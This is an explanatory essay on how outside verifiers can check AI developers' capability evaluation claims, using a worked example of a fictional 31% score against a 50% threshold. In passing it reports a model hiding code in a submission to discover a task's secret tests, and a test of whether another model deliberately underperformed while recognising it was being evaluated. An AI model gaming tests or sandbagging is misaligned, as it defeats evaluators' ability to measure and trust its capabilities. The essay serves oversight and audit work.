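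Reruns also make it easier to find causes. Trials need many patients because the patients in two groups differ by chance. A verifier can give one model the same task with and without a tool, and attribute any consistent difference to the tool. If a model has exploited a loophole in a task, the verifier can close the loophole and run the task again.

However, rerunning an evaluation under the same conditions reproduces any consistent fault, such as a poor rubric, a small token budget or a model that habitually underperforms. To find the most a model can do, testers have to vary the conditions and keep trying. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that this can make a test significantly more expensive and says the science of doing it is at an early stage. The developer also decides whether a rerun happens.

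### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Because a model is a file that can run again elsewhere, its owner can also load it onto a machine that hides each side's secrets from the other. Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this kind on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the model's weights hidden from the evaluators and their prompts hidden from Google.

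The test runs in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company operating it cannot read the data. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software it expects, then sends its secret files over an encrypted connection. The test program runs only after both sides approve it. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down.

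Two organisations used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, took prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 forerunner with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only a public model and public data, so the new pilot was the first in which both sides had secrets to protect.

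Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware.

The pilot gives good evidence that the prompts stayed private and that the agreed software ran, though Trask and colleagues disclose some gaps. Evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and AVERI accepted this. The method also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip makers will not conspire against the user. Here Google owned the model, operated the cloud and verified the enclave's signature, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the company they were hiding their prompts from. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, which helps, but a test on a competitor's cloud would be more convincing.

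Even a perfect enclave would not show that customers use the same version of the model, that the evaluators got its best performance, or that the prompts were a good test. Secrecy may make the best performance harder to get. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early evaluation by the organisation that became METR. Anthropic thought it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods.

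The pilot also solves the reverse of the fictional developer's problem, because it hides an outsider's questions from the company. The same method could probably show that a particular model file, run on a particular set of 400 tasks, solved 124, without the verifier reading any of the tasks. Somebody would still have to read them to judge whether they were fair.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

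Some people want a regulator to decide whether a developer may release a model. Under the FDA's system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, the company must test its product, and the regulator can veto it after seeing the results. They argue that such a system depends on conditions that AI may not yet meet. The regulator must be able to identify the product and its maker, see that tests are taking place, and measure known harms in large samples. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, for instance, and have established ways to measure the damage.

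Carpenter and Ezell think the two main obstacles for AI are that a regulator would find it hard to enforce rules on testing and release, and that there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think experience with lighter rules might overcome both.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more optimistic. It argues that a regulator could examine each of the most capable models closely, because so few companies can afford to train them, and could step in at standard stages of development. The proposal borrows mainly from aircraft certification, in which the regulator and the manufacturer agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. This addresses the worry about enforcement better than the worry about measurement, since *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements and devising reliable tests for them among its five major challenges.

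The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, it is a mistake to wait for good tests before creating a regulator.

The FDA's history partly supports this view. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from sale but not block new drugs. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell agree that regulation prompted research, but also credit advances in pharmacology and statistics that did not come from the regulator. They concede that learning by experience is dangerous if the worst harms come early. Within months, a regulator could probably force developers to run and disclose more tests, but finding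 out what the scores predict would take longer.

Opponents think approval would do more harm than good. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying one frontier model could hold back progress across the economy, and that large companies can survive the wait while start-ups cannot. The Cato Institute contends that a White House order on frontier AI has already created such a system in practice. It complains that Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks, that GPT-5.6 came out late, and that nobody knows why the models were considered too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Delay is an objection to any system of approval, but Cato's complaint about unclear standards is also an argument for prespecification, since a published pass mark would answer much of it.

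A verifier who only wants to confirm that a model solved 124 of 400 tasks can ignore much of this dispute. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measuring catastrophic risk concern what a regulator may infer from the 31% score, not whether the score is correct. Their doubts about enforcement do affect the check, because a verifier without legal powers can request the run log but can't compel its release.

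## A worked check of a secret evaluation suite

The developer in this example is invented, as are its records and scores. It has announced that its new model solved 124 of 400 secret tasks, or 31%. Its policy requires stricter safeguards at 50%, or 200 tasks. No law makes it cooperate, but it has hired a verifier and agreed to answer requests.

Throughout the check, the verifier compares any faults with the gap of 76 tasks between 124 and 200. METR graded the faults in Anthropic's February report by their effect on the conclusion, and called a fault "critical" only if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. Here, 20 misgraded tasks would call for a correction, while faults that might add up to 76 tasks would be critical.

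### The dated plan

The verifier asks for the plan, proof of its date from a third party, and the digital fingerprints of the tasks, the model and the AI grader. The developer deposited its plan on 2 March and ran the suite on 9 March. The plan allows one attempt per task and a fixed token budget, makes the first complete run the official one, and counts cheating and refusals as failures. The verifier recomputes the fingerprints from the files, and they match.

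It should also ask what the developer wants to prove. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a claim about what a model can do at its best from a comparison of models under equal conditions. "Below 50%" is a claim about the model's best. OpenAI recommends testing such claims with the strongest credible harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries). A good plan therefore explains why the developer thought its harness and token budget were sufficient.

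If the plan is missing, or dates from after the run, the verifier can still check the count of 124, but it has to assume the developer picked the measure afterwards. It should calculate the score in every reasonable way and report the highest. A mismatched fingerprint is less serious if the developer kept both versions. Suppose the developer had edited 15 tasks since the deposit, and the model failed all of them. Counting all 15 as solved gives 139, or 35%, so the verdict doesn't change, but the opinion should mention the edits.

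### The list of every run

The developer next provides a signed list of every time anyone ran any part of the suite on any saved version of the model. It includes the official run and two partial ones: a 40-task trial to test the equipment, and a run that crashed after 96 tasks. The crashed run is worth checking because a developer could stop a run in which the model was solving too many tasks. The model had solved 33 of the 96 tasks, or 34%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 31%.

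The verifier compares the list with the slides from the release meeting and a selection of staff messages, and questions four engineers separately. METR did much more of this kind of checking at Anthropic, including roughly 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The check would fail if a slide showed 47% and no listed run scored 47%. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as a different suite or an older model, and the log of that run would show whether it is true. If the developer can't produce the log, the verifier should stop relying on the list and decline to give an opinion until it has another way of counting the runs.

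### Recomputing the 124

The verifier now needs the run log, the scoring code and the preserved grader. It counts 400 rows, of which 124 are marked as solved. It then reruns the grader on the stored answers and gets 126, because three borderline answers change from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. The two sides had agreed beforehand to accept a difference of up to five tasks.

A total of 139 would be outside that limit, and somebody would have to read each answer whose mark had changed. Missing rows are easier to handle. If nine of the 400 were missing and the developer couldn't recover them, the verifier would count all nine as solved, which would give a total of 133, or 33%.

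Some of the 276 failures may count as failures only because of a rule, such as one against cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in an early submission to find out what a task's secret tests contained. In this example's log, the developer failed ten attempts for cheating, and the model refused the task in another six. Neither group shows that the model lacked the ability. Counting all 16 as solved brings the total solved to 140, or 35%.

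### Comparing the logs with the computing records

A complete run takes 500 chip-hours, or 1.25 per task, so the trial of 40 tasks should have used 50 chip-hours and the crashed run 120. With the official run, the expected total is 670. The verifier asks for job-by-job records for the three months before the announcement and finds 690 chip-hours of jobs that loaded both this model and the test software. The unexplained 20 chip-hours would cover 16 tasks, too few to matter. If the verifier had found 1,190 chip-hours, the most likely explanation would be a second complete run, and it would ask for that job's output.

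Developers are most likely to resist this step. Anthropic gives computing and training information as an example of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of accounting technically challenging, and expect verifiers at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing on trust. A possible compromise is a list of jobs without project names, showing only each job's start time, its chip-hours and the fingerprint of the model it loaded. The verifier could then pick a few jobs for the developer to explain.

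The fictional developer has three computing clusters and opens the records of only one. The verifier can't rule out a run on the other two, so it has to qualify its opinion. It should also ask a senior executive to certify that the list of runs is complete.

Even full records could miss a small rehearsal. Before depositing its plan, a developer could estimate its score by running only 100 randomly chosen tasks. This would take 125 chip-hours and predict the full score to within about eight points, if the model performs consistently from run to run.

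### Regrading 59 of the failures

The verifier needs to check whether the grader marked correct answers wrong, so it draws 59 of the 276 failed answers at random. It mixes in 20 answers marked correct and removes the marks, because engineers who knew that the grader had failed every answer might simply agree with it. The engineers read all 79 answers and find no grading errors among the 59.

By the auditor's formula, 59 clean items let the verifier be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the 276 failures, or 14 tasks, were graded wrongly. Adding those 14 to the 124 passes gives 138 of 400 tasks, so correct grading would put the score at 34.5% or less.

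This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the engineers have read more than a fifth of the failures. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimated the error rates of whole datasets from relabelled samples and corrected for the size of each dataset. The same kind of correction here lowers the limit from 14 tasks to 12. A bigger worry is that the engineers might miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, the limit rises to 17 tasks and the score to 35%.

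Now suppose that they find three errors. The best estimate is that 3/59 of the failures, or 14 tasks, are wrong, but the sample could have been lucky. The exact binomial method finds the error rate p at which a sample of 59 would contain three errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ + 1,711p²(1 − p)⁵⁷ + 32,509p³(1 − p)⁵⁶ = 0.05

The solution is p = 12.6%, or 35 tasks, and the highest plausible score becomes 159 out of 400, or about 40%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a two-sided version of this method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, and notes that it tends to be cautious. The one-sided version suits this case because only a higher score would change the decision.

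| Errors found among 59 | Best estimate for all 276 | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Highest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 14 | 35 | 40% |
| 10 | 47 | 75 | just under 50% |
| 11 | 51 | 80 | 51% |

The engineers would have to find 11 errors before bad grading alone could plausibly hide a score above the threshold. Even with only three errors, the verifier should find out what caused them. If all three came from one badly written rubric, the developer should regrade every task that used it, and the verifier should then draw a new sample from the remaining tasks.

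Having found no errors, the verifier can also add up the worst cases so far. Adding the 16 cheating attempts and refusals and 14 wrongly failed tasks would bring the total to 154, or 38.5%.

### Running the suite again

The verifier picks a date, gives the developer two days' notice and sends an observer. The observer checks the fingerprints of the model and the software before the run starts. The full suite takes 500 chip-hours, so there is little reason to rerun only part of it.

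Two honestly conducted runs will differ by chance. If each has a standard error of 2.3 points, their scores should be within about 6.4 points of each other 95% of the time, so a result between 98 and 150 tasks solved would be consistent with the original. The new run's result is 129 tasks, or 32%.

A result of 171, or 43%, would still be below the threshold, but chance probably wouldn't explain the difference from the published score. The verifier would compare the settings line by line and run the suite a third time. If it couldn't find the cause, it should report the supervised score and say that it couldn't reproduce the published one. If the developer refused the rerun, the verifier would have only old records and would have to offer less assurance in its opinion.

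The watched run does not show that customers use the model that was tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model, which they could use to check whether the deployed version matches the tested one.

### What could still be wrong

The developer has now passed every step except the search for other runs. Its model might still be capable of much more than 31%.

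A larger token budget might be enough to show it. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a test of hacking ability from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest budget. Research tasks may respond differently, but a 59% improvement would raise the score from 124 tasks to 197, three short of the threshold. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when they stop. The supervised rerun used the same budget as the original, so the verifier would need separate experiments with stronger settings.

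The model might also have deliberately underperformed. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it know that high scores might block its deployment, and it still answered correctly. This result is less reassuring because in 52% of those samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples.

The tasks may also be too small to represent the work that decides how good the next model will be, such as choosing what to try in a training run that is too expensive to repeat. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied partly on people who do this work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Regrading the 276 failures would not have produced that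 information.

### The signed opinion

Before signing, the verifier sends the developer a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and keeps its replies on file. The published opinion can be short. Jurkovic and colleagues needed only a few sentences at the top of their review to state what they had worked from, and to disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. An opinion on the fictional score might read:

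> The developer states that model M solved 124 of 400 secret tasks (31%). In our opinion this is accurate in all material respects, except that we could search for undeclared runs on only one of three computing clusters. We regraded 59 of the 276 failures and found no errors. With 95% confidence, correct grading would raise the score to at most 34.5%. In our supervised rerun, the model scored 32%. We express no opinion on whether better tools or larger budgets would raise the score, or whether the tasks represent frontier research. The developer redacted nothing. This opinion expires on 30 September, or earlier if the model, tools or token budget change.

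The second sentence makes this a qualified opinion. The 95% applies only to grading errors, because nobody can estimate a similar figure for the chance of an undeclared run.

The longer report behind it should cover the verifier's conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one member of its November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

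### If there were nine runs

Suppose instead that the developer's list shows nine complete runs under the same settings, and that the developer reported the lowest score. The numbers of tasks solved were 124, 131, 133, 136, 138, 139, 141, 144 and 150.

The published figure is still a correct count for one run. But the average is 137, or 34%, and a reader who saw only the 31% would not know that the developer had eight higher scores. If the run with 124 wasn't the first, the developer also broke its own plan.

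The verdict on safeguards still holds. Even the best run is 50 tasks short of the threshold, and if it was graded as accurately as the regraded run, correcting the errors would add at most about 12 tasks, bringing it to 162, or 41%. The verifier should ask the developer to publish all nine scores, and can then give an opinion on the corrected statement. If the developer refuses, the opinion needs a second exception: "The developer completed nine runs and published the lowest. The scores ranged from 31% to 37.5%, with an average of 34%."

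The case would be different if one of the nine runs had used a larger token budget and solved 212 tasks, or 53%. The developer could correctly say that 124 was the official score because its plan had fixed the smaller budget in advance, but it would also know that its model could pass the threshold. The verifier should then give an adverse opinion on any claim that the model's ability is below 50%, whatever opinion it gives on the count.

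In the worst case, the developer lists one run, but the computing records show 4,500 chip-hours, enough for nine. Because the signed list is false, the verifier can no longer rely on the developer's other statements without outside support, and it should withhold even the qualified opinion.

### How much work this takes

The figures below are rough estimates for a suite of this size when the developer responds promptly. Regrading is the largest item because it requires experienced engineers, who need about two hours for each of the 79 answers.

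| Step | Estimated person-days | Access needed | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | 3 | Plan and fingerprints | Low |
| List of runs | 8 | Staff, slides and selected messages | High |
| Recomputing the score | 5 | Run log, scoring code and grader | Medium |
| Computing records | 15 | Job records from every cluster | Very high |
| Regrading | 20 | 79 tasks with transcripts and solutions | High |
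| Supervised rerun | 7 | The model on a machine the verifier can inspect | Medium |
| Opinion | 10 | Drafts, replies and disputes over redactions | Low |

The total is 68 person-days, about half as many as METR used for its November assessment of Anthropic. Some of the access could be less intrusive than it looks. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies a rival's secrets in a closed environment and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Two members of the verifier's staff could read the computing records under the same arrangement and tell their colleagues only whether any job remained unexplained.

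The check would probably take more calendar time than the number of working days suggests. METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March 2026, sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final versions on 27 April. The review took more than seven weeks, even though it involved no regrading or supervised runs. If the fictional verifier started on the day of the announcement and worked at the same pace, customers would have been using the model for almost two months before anyone outside the company confirmed the 31%.
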